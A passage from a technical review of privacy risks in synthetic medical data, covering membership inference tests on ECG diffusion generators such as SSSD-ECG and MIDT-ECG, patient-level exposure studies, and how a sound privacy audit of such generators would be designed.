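SSSD-ECG is a widely used diffusion model for generating ECGs. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2023) trained it on eight of the ten parts of PTB-XL in *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models*. Training works as in the blood pressure example, but with whole ECGs instead of single readings. *FlowECG* (2025), which uses SSSD-ECG as its baseline, reports that SSSD-ECG uses 200 noise levels. SSSD-ECG's layers are designed to track patterns over long sequences, since a rhythm can take several seconds to become apparent.

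Each ECG has 1,000 time points per lead, or 100 a second. The model generates eight of the twelve leads, or 8,000 numbers, and calculates the other four from two of those eight. This guarantees that the limb leads agree with each other as they do in a real recording.

The network receives the noisy ECG and the patient's labels, given as 71 yes/no entries. These cover diagnoses such as a heart attack, rhythms such as atrial fibrillation, and features of the trace's shape. After training, a user can enter a set of labels and get a new ECG that matches them.

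Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff made their synthetic version of PTB-XL by generating one ECG for each real one, using the real record's labels. The synthetic dataset therefore contains real patients' label combinations, which can leak information even if the model copies no traces. If only one patient in the training data has a certain combination of five labels, it appears in the synthetic dataset because of him, so someone who knows his diagnoses can infer that his record was used. The only person from Holland in the census data was exposed in the same way. A hospital could avoid this by leaving out combinations that only a few patients share.

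### Why narrower conditioning could expose patients

A perfectly fitted diffusion model that is given labels averages only over training records with the same labels. In the blood pressure example, suppose the patient at 160 is the only one with a certain diagnosis. Given that diagnosis, the model's best estimate is 160 at every noise level, even for a noisy value of 127 at σ = 20. Every sample for that diagnosis would then be his blood pressure.

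Adding age and sex makes the groups of recordings that share a set of statements smaller. *High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* (Sahoo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends SSSD-ECG with six age bands and two sexes. If 24 recordings share a set of statements and are spread evenly over the twelve combinations of age band and sex, each combination has only two recordings.

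This effect is weaker in real networks because they don't learn each combination separately. A model can learn what atrial fibrillation looks like from hundreds of patients and what old age looks like from thousands, then combine the two. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff found that their model could move meaningfully between sets of conditions, which suggests that it had learned more than one stored trace per label. In Dombrowski and Kainz's chest X-ray experiments, an unusual description was also not enough to make the model reproduce a marked image that appeared only once in its training data.

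Those experiments did find a risk for patients with an unusual feature that appeared repeatedly in the training data. PTB-XL is poorly suited to revealing this risk because its patients have fewer than 1.2 ECGs each on average. Hospital archives contain many more per patient; the portion of MIMIC-IV that Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues (2026) used in *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* has about five. A generator trained on such an archive would learn from several ECGs of the same patient, usually with similar labels, so good results on PTB-XL may not carry over to it.

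### An early test on single heartbeats

Delaney, Brophy and Ward (2019), in *Synthesis of Realistic ECG using Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran one of the first privacy tests on an ECG generator. They trained GANs on 72,471 short traces of normal heartbeats from one lead and kept another 18,118 for comparison. To attack the best model, they drew equal-sized samples from both groups and classified a trace as training data if any synthetic trace lay within a set Euclidean distance of it.

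About half of the traces that the attack labelled as members were in the training data, which is what guessing would achieve. When the threshold was below 0.3 times the average distance between traces, the attack found almost no members. Delaney and colleagues called these results promising.

However, all 90,589 traces came from 46 half-hour recordings, or about 2,000 per recording, and the paper describes no split by patient. Nearly every comparison beat probably came from someone whose other beats were in the training data. If the GAN had memorised the shape of each person's heartbeat, the synthetic beats would be just as close to the comparison beats as to the training beats, and the attack would still be right half the time. The test could detect only a copy of one particular beat, which matters far less to a patient than a copy of the general shape of their heartbeat.

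### A test on digital twins

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Heart Disease Detection via ECG Digital Twin Generation*, edited a healthy person's ECG to show what it might look like with a given heart disease. Their model, trained on PTB-XL, takes the signs of the disease from a reference patient's ECG and combines them with the healthy person's normal features.

Their membership attack also uses a distance threshold, but it compares features that another neural network extracted from the ECGs. Before extracting the features, the team cut each recording from just before the first heartbeat to just after the seventh and stretched it to a fixed length, which removes most differences in timing. The attack had a lower F1 score against their model than against the GANs and autoencoder they tested, at most of the thresholds. Removing the component that separates disease features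 from personal ones raised the risk.

These scores rank the generators but don't show whether any of them is safe, because the paper gives no score for guessing. The feature network could also have hidden a leak. Hu and colleagues trained it on the same ECGs they used for the generators, and if its task was to recognise diagnoses, that training would have done little to preserve the details that distinguish two people with the same disease.

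The attack tests whether a person's record was in the training data, but the person whose ECG the model edits faces a separate risk. The model is designed to keep that person's features, and the paper presents this as a success, since twins of two different people made from the same reference ECG formed clearly separate groups. A network like the one Macierzanka and colleagues built might well match such a twin to the person it was made from. That is acceptable if the twin stays in the patient's own file, but a hospital shouldn't share a collection of twins as if they were anonymous.

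### The scores for MIDT-ECG

Sahoo and colleagues report privacy scores for SSSD-ECG and three variants of it, all trained on 17,441 PTB-XL recordings. Two variants add the patient's age or sex to the labels. The third, MIDT-ECG, adds a second training loss that compares the frequencies present at each moment in the real and reconstructed signals. This improved the shape of the ECGs and cut the average error in the correlations between leads from 0.140 to 0.042.

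| Model | Membership inference risk | Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSSD-ECG | 0.0099 | 0.0047 |
| SSSD-ECG with age | 0.0045 | 0.0178 |
| SSSD-ECG with sex | 0.0036 | 0.0026 |
| MIDT-ECG | 0.0081 | −0.0009 |

The text wrongly states that MIDT-ECG had the lowest score on both measures. On membership inference, the age and sex variants both scored below 0.005. The abstract should not refer to "strong privacy guarantees", because the results are measurements from one experiment and the discussion section says they are not formal guarantees.

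A larger problem is that the paper never defines either score. *Reliable Generation of Privacy-preserving Synthetic Electronic Health Record Time Series* uses the same name, membership inference risk, for the F1 score of an attack. If MIDT-ECG's 0.0081 is also an F1 score, it is a poor measure of how safe the patients are. When an attack finds very few members, precision barely affects F1, which is about twice the true-positive rate. A score of 0.0081 then means that the attack found about 0.4% of members, or 71 of the 17,441 recordings if the team tested them all. The score would be almost the same whether the attack flagged only those 71 recordings or also wrongly flagged 71 others.

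The score might instead measure how much better the attack did than guessing, in which case 0.0081 would be a small average leak. Either way, the paper gives no margin of error, so there is no reason to read much into the 0.0018 difference between MIDT-ECG and its baseline.

The nearest-neighbour score must be the gap between held-out and training data, since it can be negative and plain adversarial accuracy can't. All four gaps are below 0.03, the limit Jiang and colleagues used for health records. But a generator whose output was 2.4% exact copies (some 400 ECGs on PTB-XL) and otherwise flawless would have a gap of about 0.018, the same as the age variant. The result doesn't show that this happened, since a comparison with the 2,203 test recordings could produce a gap of about 0.01 by chance.

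Unrealistic output also brings the gap close to zero, and there are signs of this here. A diagnostic classifier trained only on MIDT-ECG's output had an AUROC of 0.640 on real patients, and one trained only on SSSD-ECG's output had 0.541. A classifier trained on real ECGs, using only one of PTB-XL's ten parts, reached 0.901. The sex variant had the lowest membership risk but also the worst signal quality, with a correlation error of 0.267, so its low risk may only reflect worse ECGs.

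The variant conditioned on age had the largest nearest-neighbour gap, as one would expect if narrower conditioning brought output closer to individual patients. But its membership risk was less than half the baseline's, and conditioning on sex as well lowered both the gap and the risk. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether conditioning on age and sex exposes patients.

### Newer generators

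Other recent work on ECG generation has focused on quality. *FlowECG* replaces SSSD-ECG's diffusion process with flow matching, a related method that needs fewer steps to generate a signal, and aims to compare the two on quality and computational efficiency.

Kranz, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring latent diffusion models for ECG generation on the minute scale*, trained diffusion models on compressed ECGs from stroke patients. The model with the longest output generates 320 seconds at a time. Their abstract reports tests of heart rate, heart rate variability and the shape of the trace, but no privacy test.

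Such a model would be a good candidate for a test of memorisation and membership inference. Everyone in the training data had a stroke, so showing that a person's record was included would reveal a diagnosis. A 320-second recording also contains several hundred of the same person's heartbeats. One version of the model fills in missing stretches of an ECG, so a user could give it part of a real patient's trace and check whether it reproduces the rest exactly. This is similar to prompting a next-event model with the start of a patient's history.

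### What a sound audit would need

An audit should be able to recognise a copy that starts a moment later or runs at a different heart rate. Dynamic time warping does this by lining up two signals before comparing them. If D(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i points of one trace, x, to the first j points of another, y, then

D(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

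The three options in the minimum move one trace, the other or both forward a step. For example, a trace of 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 can be compared with a copy delayed by one point, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, and with a flat line of zeros. Point by point, the squared differences from the original add up to 50 for the delayed copy and 25 for the flat line, so the flat line looks like the better match. With time warping, the total is 0 for the delayed copy and still 25 for the flat line.

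Delaney and colleagues knew that time warping could catch shifted or stretched copies, but they found it too slow and left it for future work. The full calculation for a pair of 1,000-point leads computes a grid of a million cells, and comparing 17,441 synthetic ECGs with as many real ones means checking 304 million pairs. An auditor could compare typical beats first, as Macierzanka and colleagues did, and run time warping only on the closest pairs.

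The auditor has to limit how far the points may move, because unlimited warping can turn a normal spike into the wide one of a conduction fault, which would create false matches. Stretching the whole trace evenly, as Hu and colleagues did, would make two recordings of one person at different heart rates look less alike than they are. When the heart speeds up, the pause between beats shortens much more than the spike does, so stretching evenly makes the spike of a fast heartbeat look too wide.

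The non-members must come from the same source as the members, with no patient in both groups. When Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues attacked two ECG classifiers, the attack's AUROC was below 0.6 with non-members from the same hospital and above 0.95 with non-members from some outside collections. The higher AUROC was mainly due to differences between the collections.

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a sound ECG audit from that year, but it tested encoders (models that turn an ECG into an embedding) rather than generators. It combined the evidence from many ten-second windows into one score per person, set the threshold on separate people and reported the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. An audit of generators could do all of this too.

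Wang and colleagues, however, took their non-members from different datasets than their members. On two small datasets, attacks on the embeddings of two encoders identified every member, but an attack that recognised the recording equipment could have done the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that tracing a person to a contributing institution is a privacy risk in itself. Many of their true-positive rates are simple fractions such as 1/3 and 3/8, which suggests that some test groups contained only a handful of people, too few to measure a 1% false-positive rate.

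An audit would have to test whether a synthetic ECG comes from the same person as a training ECG, as well as whether it is the same trace. *CheXGenBench* (2025) already does this for chest X-rays, using a Siamese network to estimate whether a synthetic and a real image show the same patient, alongside two ordinary distance measures. It counts a synthetic X-ray as re-identified if the network's score passes a threshold for any training image.

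That rule would fail with the ECG network. At its standard threshold, the network wrongly matched about 6% of pairs from different people, so each synthetic ECG would match roughly 1,100 of the 17,441 training recordings by mistake. The auditor would need a much stricter threshold, and would have to check whether synthetic ECGs match training patients more often than they match held-out patients.

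The most realistic audit would imitate an attacker who has an ECG of the target that was not used in training. The auditor would hold out one ECG from each training patient, then use it to look for that patient in the synthetic data. Repeating the search for patients who had no ECGs in training would show how many matches occur by chance. The auditor should also plant delayed, sped-up and slightly altered copies of training ECGs in the synthetic data to check that the test finds them.

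As of December 2026, no published audit of an ECG generator appears to combine these checks, although the data for one exist. PTB-XL has at most 2,930 patients with a second recording, but the portion of MIMIC-IV mentioned above has more than 110,000 patients with about five ECGs each.

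## Can a few patients be exposed when the average attack fails?

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on 10,000 patients, and an attack identifies 10 of them with certainty but can only guess about the other 9,990. The 10 score higher than every non-member, and each of the rest beats a random non-member half the time, so the AUROC is

(10 × 1 + 9,990 × 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.5005

If an auditor compares these members with 10,000 held-out patients, the margin of error is about 0.008, so this result looks like guessing. The attack's advantage is clear only in the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack catches 1.1% of members, where guessing would catch 1%. At 0.01%, it catches 0.11%, eleven times the rate from guessing. But measuring a false-positive rate of 0.01% takes at least 10,000 non-members. An auditor might also dismiss 0.11% as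 negligible, although it includes ten people whose membership the attack has revealed.

### Scoring patients one at a time

To find those ten people, an auditor has to measure the attack's success for each patient separately. Knolle, Menten and colleagues did this for seven medical datasets in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Nature, June 2026). They attacked diagnostic classifiers, which predict a diagnosis or outcome from a patient's data but do not generate records, so the study is only indirect evidence about generative models.

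Five of the datasets contain images, two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs and scans of the back of the eye. The other two are PTB-XL, which contains ECGs, and MIMIC-IV-ED, which contains 418,007 emergency department records from 201,213 patients at the Boston hospital that also supplied the data for MIMIC-IV.

For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Any given record was therefore in the training data of 100 models and missing from that of the other 100. They then looked at the probability, p, that each model gave to the correct answer for that record, and converted it to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), because logits follow a bell curve more closely than probabilities do. If both groups of logits follow bell curves, the record's own AUROC is

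AUROC = Φ((mean with − mean without) / √(spread with² + spread without²))

Here the spreads are standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose models trained without a certain X-ray typically give the correct diagnosis a probability of 73%, and models trained with it give 95%. The logits are 1 and 3, so the gap is 2. If both spreads are 0.5, the fraction is 2 / 0.71, or 2.83, and the AUROC is 0.998. This is the chance that a model trained on the X-ray gives the correct diagnosis a higher probability than a model trained without it.

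A patient's score is the highest score among their records, since linking one record to the model is enough to link the patient. This assumes that the attacker holds the most revealing record. The team split the data by patient after finding that assigning records to models one by one underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records.

With 100 models in each group, a record that leaves no trace will score 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.04. The women in the mammogram dataset have more than 18 images each on average, and the highest of 18 such scores would be about 0.57 by chance if the errors were independent. A patient score slightly above 0.5 therefore means little, but chance could not produce one near 1.

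### Near-perfect scores for some patients

In every dataset, the attack did little better than guessing overall, but a small group of patients had scores close to 1. The models were not crudely overfitted, because Knolle and colleagues took steps to prevent this and kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data. The models also diagnosed nearly as well as published ones.

*Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, puts the attacker's certainty about some patients at nearly 100%. That holds for the very highest scores, but less so at 0.95, the team's threshold for near-perfect success. Suppose the attack's signal has the same spread for members, whose records were in the training data, as for non-members. An attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate would then identify a member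 with a score of 0.95 only half the time, and one with a score of 0.998 about 95% of the time. Even at 0.998, if only one in 100 such people were members, about half of the attacker's identifications would be wrong.

Larger models exposed more people. This table gives the share of patients in the skin dataset who scored at least 0.95:

| Model | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Small residual network | None |
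| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, images 64 pixels wide | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same transformer, images 128 pixels wide | 1 in 10 |

The dataset has 16,523 images, so 1 in 10,000 means one or two of them. It has no patient identifiers, so the team counted each image as a separate patient. The largest increase came from giving the same type of network more detailed images, so the number of parameters doesn't fully explain the trend. The team used the same training settings for every model size, and some of the increase may come from settings that suited the larger models poorly. The trend was similar but weaker on one of the chest X-ray datasets.

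The largest jump in exposure also came with a clear improvement in diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues connect the two through a theory that a model has to fit unusual training examples individually if it is to do well on unusual new cases. If that is right, hospitals will find it hardest to protect privacy in models for rare diseases. (Training with differential privacy lowered the scores in their experiments.)

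### Which groups are over-represented

The team then took the 1% of records with the highest scores in each dataset and checked whose they were. In MIMIC-IV-ED, patients insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes, appeared among these records 126% more often than in the dataset as a whole. Black patients appeared 31% more often and patients with cancer 18% more often.

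The mammogram results were more extreme. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were nearly 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the full dataset, and images of extremely dense breasts were more than 8 times as common. The models were trained to predict only breast density, without labels showing which images contained tumours.

Most of the strongly over-represented groups made up less than 20% of their dataset. However, the correlation between group size and over-representation was only weak to moderate, so being in a small group explains only part of the risk.

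The top 1% is defined by rank, so in a dataset where only a few patients score near 1, most records in that group may be only mildly exposed. These percentages therefore do not mean that an attacker is 126% more likely to identify a Medicaid patient. The comparison shows who would be hurt first if attacks improved or the hospital trained a larger model.

### Attackers with part of a record

Most of these tests gave the attacker the patient's complete record, so Knolle and colleagues repeated two of them with partial records. For MIMIC-IV-ED, they kept 20 of the 64 facts about each visit (age, sex, main complaints and the measurements a nurse takes on arrival) and set the others to zero. For PTB-XL, they kept only lead I, one of the twelve voltage traces. The attacks generally became less successful, but some patients still had high scores.

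The result does not show that the attack would work with a trace from the patient's watch taken on another day, because Lead I came from the same ten-second recording that the model had trained on. The attack also uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so for MIMIC-IV-ED the attacker would have to know whether the hospital admitted the patient.

### An attack on two public models

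The patient-level scores required training hundreds of models, which a real attacker might not be able to do. To show that an attack could take little computation, Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from the Boston hospital. They used RMIA, the variant of the likelihood-ratio attack that needs few comparison models. Their only comparison model was a ready-made one trained on a third collection, PadChest, so they had no models to train and could run the attack on an ordinary computer.

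Knolle and colleagues tested 25,000 X-rays from each collection. The AUROC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model. But the non-members for each model were X-rays from the other hospital, so the attack may partly have detected which hospital an image came from. Each model could be more confident about images from its own hospital, including ones it never saw. A difference in difficulty between the two hospitals' images cannot alone explain both results, because it would have pushed one of the AUROCs below 0.5. They note that the scores are not comparable with those from tests on a single dataset, but argue that a real attacker would face the same mixture of sources.

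### Do generators also expose a few patients?

Knolle and colleagues expect their method to work on generators with little modification, but they left this to future work because of the computation it would take. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle plans to study generators next.

The formula needs only a number that a model assigns to a record, such as a diffusion model's loss. Applied to the losses in the earlier likelihood-ratio attack example, with the sign reversed because members have lower losses, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.996 for the woman with a transplant and 0.56 for the man with high blood pressure. An audit that averaged her result with those of thousands of men like him would not reveal her exposure.

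Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) measured the risk to individual people from synthetic data, though on a smaller scale, in *Synthetic Data -- Anonymisation Groundhog Day*. They trained three kinds of generator on samples of 1,000 patients from Texas hospital discharge records and produced 1,000 synthetic records from each. The attacker saw the synthetic records, had 10,000 similar real ones and trained shadow models with and without the target.

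The researchers ran the attack on five patients chosen at random and five unusual ones, such as people with very high hospital bills or an unusually high risk of dying. For the random patients, the attacker did hardly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. For four of the five unusual patients, the attacker was right more than 60% of the time on average with every generator, and for one of them more than 99% of the time when the generator was CTGAN. This attack used only simple summaries of each column, such as its average and variance. One enormous bill can shift both in a dataset of 1,000 patients, and the synthetic data may show that shift even if the generator doesn't copy the patient's record.

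Exposure also depended on the generator. When CTGAN produced the data, the attacker was right more than 85% of the time about three of the unusual patients. He was less accurate about the same three when the generator picked each column's value independently. Stadler and colleagues concluded that a hospital can't predict how well synthetic data will protect a given patient.

### Finding the exposed records

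Attacks of this kind are slow. In *Achilles' Heels*, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023) needed between 1.5 and 6 hours per person, so attacking everyone in a dataset of 1,000 people could take 250 days. To choose the people most worth attacking, they scored each person by the average distance from their record to the five most similar real records. People with few close neighbours get the highest scores.

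They tested this on census data from Britain and the United States, again with training sets of 1,000. Synthpop generates each column from the earlier ones using decision trees, and BayNet uses a network of probabilities linking related columns. For each way of choosing targets, they attacked ten people, with thousands of shadow models for each. These are the average AUROCs:

| How they chose the ten people | UK, Synthpop | UK, BayNet | US, Synthpop | US, BayNet |
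|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| A rare value in one column | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Far from their nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In the British data, the attack on BayNet had an AUROC of 0.86 for the ten most isolated people. An auditor who ran the same attack on ten random people would have concluded that BayNet leaked almost nothing.

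The distance score is a good way to prove that a generator leaks, but it can't show that the people it doesn't flag are safe. When Yao and colleagues attacked everyone in one training set, they found that the score had missed a significant proportion of those at risk.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, found even less connection between being unusual and being exposed. They fine-tuned a small language model on several collections, including 604 hospital discharge summaries, and attacked the text it generated. The attack had an AUROC of 0.55 on the summaries that differed most from the rest, compared with 0.59 on summaries chosen at random. With reference data, these scores rose to 0.60 and 0.66. Summaries with rare combinations of diagnoses were slightly easier to attack than random ones, with an AUROC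 of 0.62 without reference data and 0.69 with it.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether any of five features, including a text's length and how many rare phrases it contained, could predict which records leaked. They ran 210 tests and found no reliable link, but each test used at most 71 records, so it could detect only fairly strong links. Their clearest evidence that unusual records can be more exposed came from legal documents. When they mixed unusual and random documents and attacked both in the same way, the attack caught 50% of the unusual ones and 12% of the random ones at a 5% false-positive rate. The difference in AUROC was only 0.07 and could have been due to chance.

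They also report that when they trained with differential privacy, a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage, which they compare with the 10% that an even spread would give. This comparison exaggerates the concentration. If no record leaked anything and the scores were random noise around zero, the top tenth would still hold about 44% of the total positive score, so the 40% is not evidence that a few records carry most of the risk.

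### The rest of the training set matters

How exposed a person is also depends on who else is in the data. The woman with the transplant stands out if she is the only young transplant patient in a training set, but she may not if there are twenty others. Most evaluations train each test model on a new random sample of people, so her score is an average over training sets in which she stands out and others in which she doesn't.

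Guépin, Krco and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Lost in the Averages* (2024). They fixed a training set of 1,000 people from the US census data and trained Synthpop on it many times. In half of the runs they replaced the target with someone else. They otherwise varied only the random choices made in training. They then compared each person's AUROC with the one from the usual method of drawing new samples.

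The two methods gave the same average AUROC over all the people (0.60) but different scores for individuals. With Synthpop on US data, 94% of the people whose AUROC was above 0.8 in the fixed training set scored 0.8 or less with the usual method. The figure for BayNet was 73%, and on British census data it was 94% for Synthpop and 67% for BayNet. Some of these people may only have moved from just above 0.8 to just below it. However, in the Synthpop test on US data, the two methods differed by more than 0.1 for 15% of the people, and by as much as 0.26.

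Guépin and colleagues found that knowing every other record in the training set raised an attacker's average AUROC from 0.60 to 0.79 when they fixed the training set, but only to 0.64 when they drew new samples. They accept that few real attackers would know so much.

The scores in the Nature study are also averages of this kind, because each of the 200 models trained on a different random half of the patients. They may understate the risk to some patients from a particular model and overstate it for others. The error is probably smaller in that study than in a dataset of 1,000 people. Guépin and colleagues suspect that small datasets are affected most, and when they attacked an image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures, the usual method missed 40% of the high-risk records. For a generator trained on a clinical trial, an auditor should train the comparison models on the trial's own patients,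 leaving out one patient at a time.

According to *Position* (2026), a paper on privacy claims about synthetic data, synthetic data lowers the risk for typical people and increases it for unusual ones. The evidence supports only part of this. Synthetic data cannot make a patient easier to find than publishing the real records would, because an attacker who has the real records can look the patient up. At worst, it gives almost no protection, as for the Texas patient with CTGAN. Compared with publishing nothing, it adds some risk for everyone whose data the generator retained, and usually more for unusual people.

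### When being in the data reveals little

A near-perfect score does not always mean that a patient would be harmed. Membership in a general hospital dataset such as MIMIC-IV reveals little, and Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing it may be harmless.

Tonekaboni and colleagues add the condition that a model fails their membership test only if the information that reveals membership also singles out one person. This is useful but may not exclude much, because exact blood pressure, temperature, heart rate, age and sex could well single out one visit among several hundred thousand.

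Membership in a training set reveals more when the patients were selected by disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test alone doesn't reveal that someone has cancer, but proof that the model was trained on it does. The university's press release describes a hypothetical case in which an insurer learns of the link years after successful treatment and charges the patient more, and the patient never finds out why.

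## What does a failed attack prove?

According to Baschet and colleagues, *A scoping review of privacy and utility metrics in medical synthetic data* (Kaabachi et al., 2025) covered five years of literature and found that most papers presenting synthetic medical data never test its privacy. A study that reports even a failed attack has therefore done more than most to test privacy. The reviewers sorted evaluations into four kinds: general resemblance to the real data, usefulness for a specific task, fairness, and privacy. Most studies covered only one or two. One of the reviewers, Bogdan Kulynych, describes the common assumption that synthetic data protect privacy automatically as "a dangerous myth" in *Scoping the Landscape*, an interview published by SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data.

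Researchers who run an attack often treat its failure as proof of safety. Masud and Hasan write in their ethics section that they "empirically verified" privacy, citing attacks with an AUROC of about 0.50. Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021), in *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, go further in evaluating a generator made by their own company, Syntegra. In one test, they split the patients into two halves, train a generator on each, and guess that each patient belongs to the half whose synthetic records include the closer match. They write that if these guesses are no better than chance, this "precludes any identity or information disclosure".

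A statistical test can't reject the hypothesis that an attack's success rate differs from 50%, as one paper proposes, because any data that fit a rate of 50% also fit a rate of 50.01%. One of the paper's datasets has 6,800 heart-failure patients. If the attack guessed right for exactly half of them, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points. The true rate could still be 51.2%, which could mean that the attack always identifies about 160 of the patients and guesses about the rest.

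### A stronger attack may succeed

A successful attack shows that the data leak at least as much information as it extracted. A hospital needs to know how well the best possible attack would do, and any single attack may fall short of that. In theory, the best attack on a patient compares how likely the published data would be with and without that patient's record in training. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large neural network, so every real attack is an approximation, and some are very poor. Cheng and Bahmani's attack on TabDDPM went from near guessing to clear success once they kept the columns' errors separate, although the generator leaked just as much both times.

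An attacker who has the patient's whole record may not be the worst case. Pilgram and colleagues simulated a membership test on several datasets and found that the more attributes the attacker used, the lower the measured risk was on average. This could happen if a patient's record has 30 diagnosis codes and a generator retains a rare combination of three but varies the other 27. An attacker would then find a match by searching for those three codes, but no close match by comparing all 30. To be sure of the worst case, an auditor would have to try every subset of attributes, and 20 attributes have more than a million subsets. An attacker could also shorten the diagnosis codes to broader categories before matching, a strategy that Pilgram and colleagues leave to future research.

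A failed attack on one dataset is also weak evidence that attacks will fail on another. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compares three generators of patient records, and membership attacks on all three did no better than chance when the training data came from MIMIC-IV. On AI-READI, a diabetes research dataset, the attack had some success against EHRDiff (AUROC 0.601) and the paper's own generator, RLSyn (0.544), but none against a GAN called EMR-WGAN (0.501).

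The GAN's records were also the least useful. Classifiers trained on them had an AUROC of 0.747 on real AI-READI patients, compared with 0.871 for EHRDiff. An attack can fail because the generator learned little about any patient.

### Would the attack have noticed a leak?

When a laboratory tests blood for a virus, it also tests a sample known to contain the virus. If that sample comes back negative, the laboratory throws out the whole run. Privacy tests need the same kind of positive control, in this case a generator or dataset known to leak. Without one, an AUROC of 0.5 could mean either that there was no leak to find or that the attack can't detect leaks. Several attacks in the intensive-care audit failed even when they were given the real training data.

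The deliberately overfitted model that Stibbe and colleagues trained on 1,000 patients is a good control for tests that use canaries. They counted how often the model gave a patient's correct random label a score above 0.95, and subtracted how often it scored the wrong label that high. The difference was 0.925 for training patients and −0.001 for held-out patients. The held-out patients are a negative control, since a test that found a leak there would be faulty.

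This control shows only that the test detects an extreme leak. Nearly all the training patients had scores close to the maximum, so Stibbe and colleagues couldn't use the experiment to check whether patients with higher canary scores are also easier to reconstruct. An auditor therefore needs controls with leaks of several sizes.

For an attack on synthetic records, the auditor could take the dataset that the hospital plans to publish and replace some records with slightly altered copies of 10 training patients, then 50, then 200. She would run the attack each time with the same distance, threshold and test patients. If the attack fails on the original dataset, that failure can rule out only leaks at least as large as the smallest one the attack detected in these trials. If she tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the margin of error on the AUROC is about 0.025. Fifty copied patients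 would raise the AUROC by about 0.025 and ten by only 0.005, so an AUROC of 0.5 on the original dataset could rule out 50 or more copied patients but not ten.

A generator can leak information about a person without copying their record. The person from Holland in Yao and colleagues' census data was exposed although no synthetic record was a near-copy of theirs. The auditor should therefore also test a generator she has trained for far too long on a small sample, because such a generator may leak in ways she hasn't thought of.

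Canaries don't help if the pass mark is wrong. Mendelevitch and Lesh propose inserting random markers into the training data and ranking all possible markers by how probable the trained model finds them. A marker's exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible markers) − log₂(rank)

With 1,024 possible markers, the one ranked first has the maximum exposure of 10 and the one ranked tenth has 6.7. The test counts the risk as low if the average exposure of the inserted markers is below log₂(number of possible markers), which is 10 here. If the model had memorised ten inserted markers perfectly, they would take the first ten places and average only 7.8. With ten inserted markers, the test would therefore count the risk as low however much the model had memorised.

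### What a median threshold hides

HALO's developers and Jiang and colleagues labelled the closest half of the people as members, which forces the attacker to label people as members even when he has no evidence about them.

Suppose that a test has equal numbers of members and non-members, and that the attacker can identify a share f of the members with certainty and can only guess about everyone else. The certain members all fall in the closest half. The rest of that half is a random mixture, and the share of labels that are right works out as

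accuracy = 1 / (2 − f)

If 5% of members were completely exposed and the attack guessed at random for everyone else, its accuracy would be 51.3%, close to the 51.4% that Jiang and colleagues measured for HALO. The 50.1% that HALO's developers reported for outpatients is what they would have got with 400 of 100,000 members completely exposed. Neither figure shows that anyone was exposed, because small errors or a faint leak spread over all members would give the same result. The developers could have checked by counting how many of the few people with the closest matches were members.

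### When the comparison group gives the answer away

An attack can look stronger than it is if the members and non-members come from different years or hospitals, because it can then separate them without learning anything from the generator. American hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10 in 2015. An auditor who used patients from before the switch as members and later patients as non-members could get an AUROC close to 1 from the format of the codes alone. Differences between hospitals can be nearly as obvious, as Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues found with their ECG classifiers.

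When a generator is trained only on people with HIV, the usual membership test compares people in the training data with people outside it who also have HIV. The test therefore can't show whether an attacker could find out who has HIV.

A fair test would include people with HIV who were not in the training data, and would give the attacker only what he could plausibly know. If the test added only people without HIV, the attack would separate them from people with HIV even if the generator had memorised nobody, because synthetic HIV patients resemble real HIV patients, including those who were never in the training data. An attacker who has the target's full record can tell whether the target has HIV without a generator.

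An auditor can detect these problems by running the same attack on a second generator, trained on other patients from the members' hospital and years. This generator can't have memorised the members, so if the attack still appears to identify them, it is relying on signs of where or when the records were made.

### Why a successful attack may matter little

An attack can also work exactly as measured and still tell an attacker very little about any one person. Suppose a generator was trained on the records of 1,000 people from a population of 100,000, and an attack identifies 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Run on the whole population, it correctly flags 100 members and wrongly flags 990 of the 99,000 other people, so only about 9% of the people it flags are members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the same 10% of members identified, it wrongly flags 99 people, and about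 half of the people it flags are members.

In general, if p is the share of the population who are members, the share of accusations that are right is

(TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

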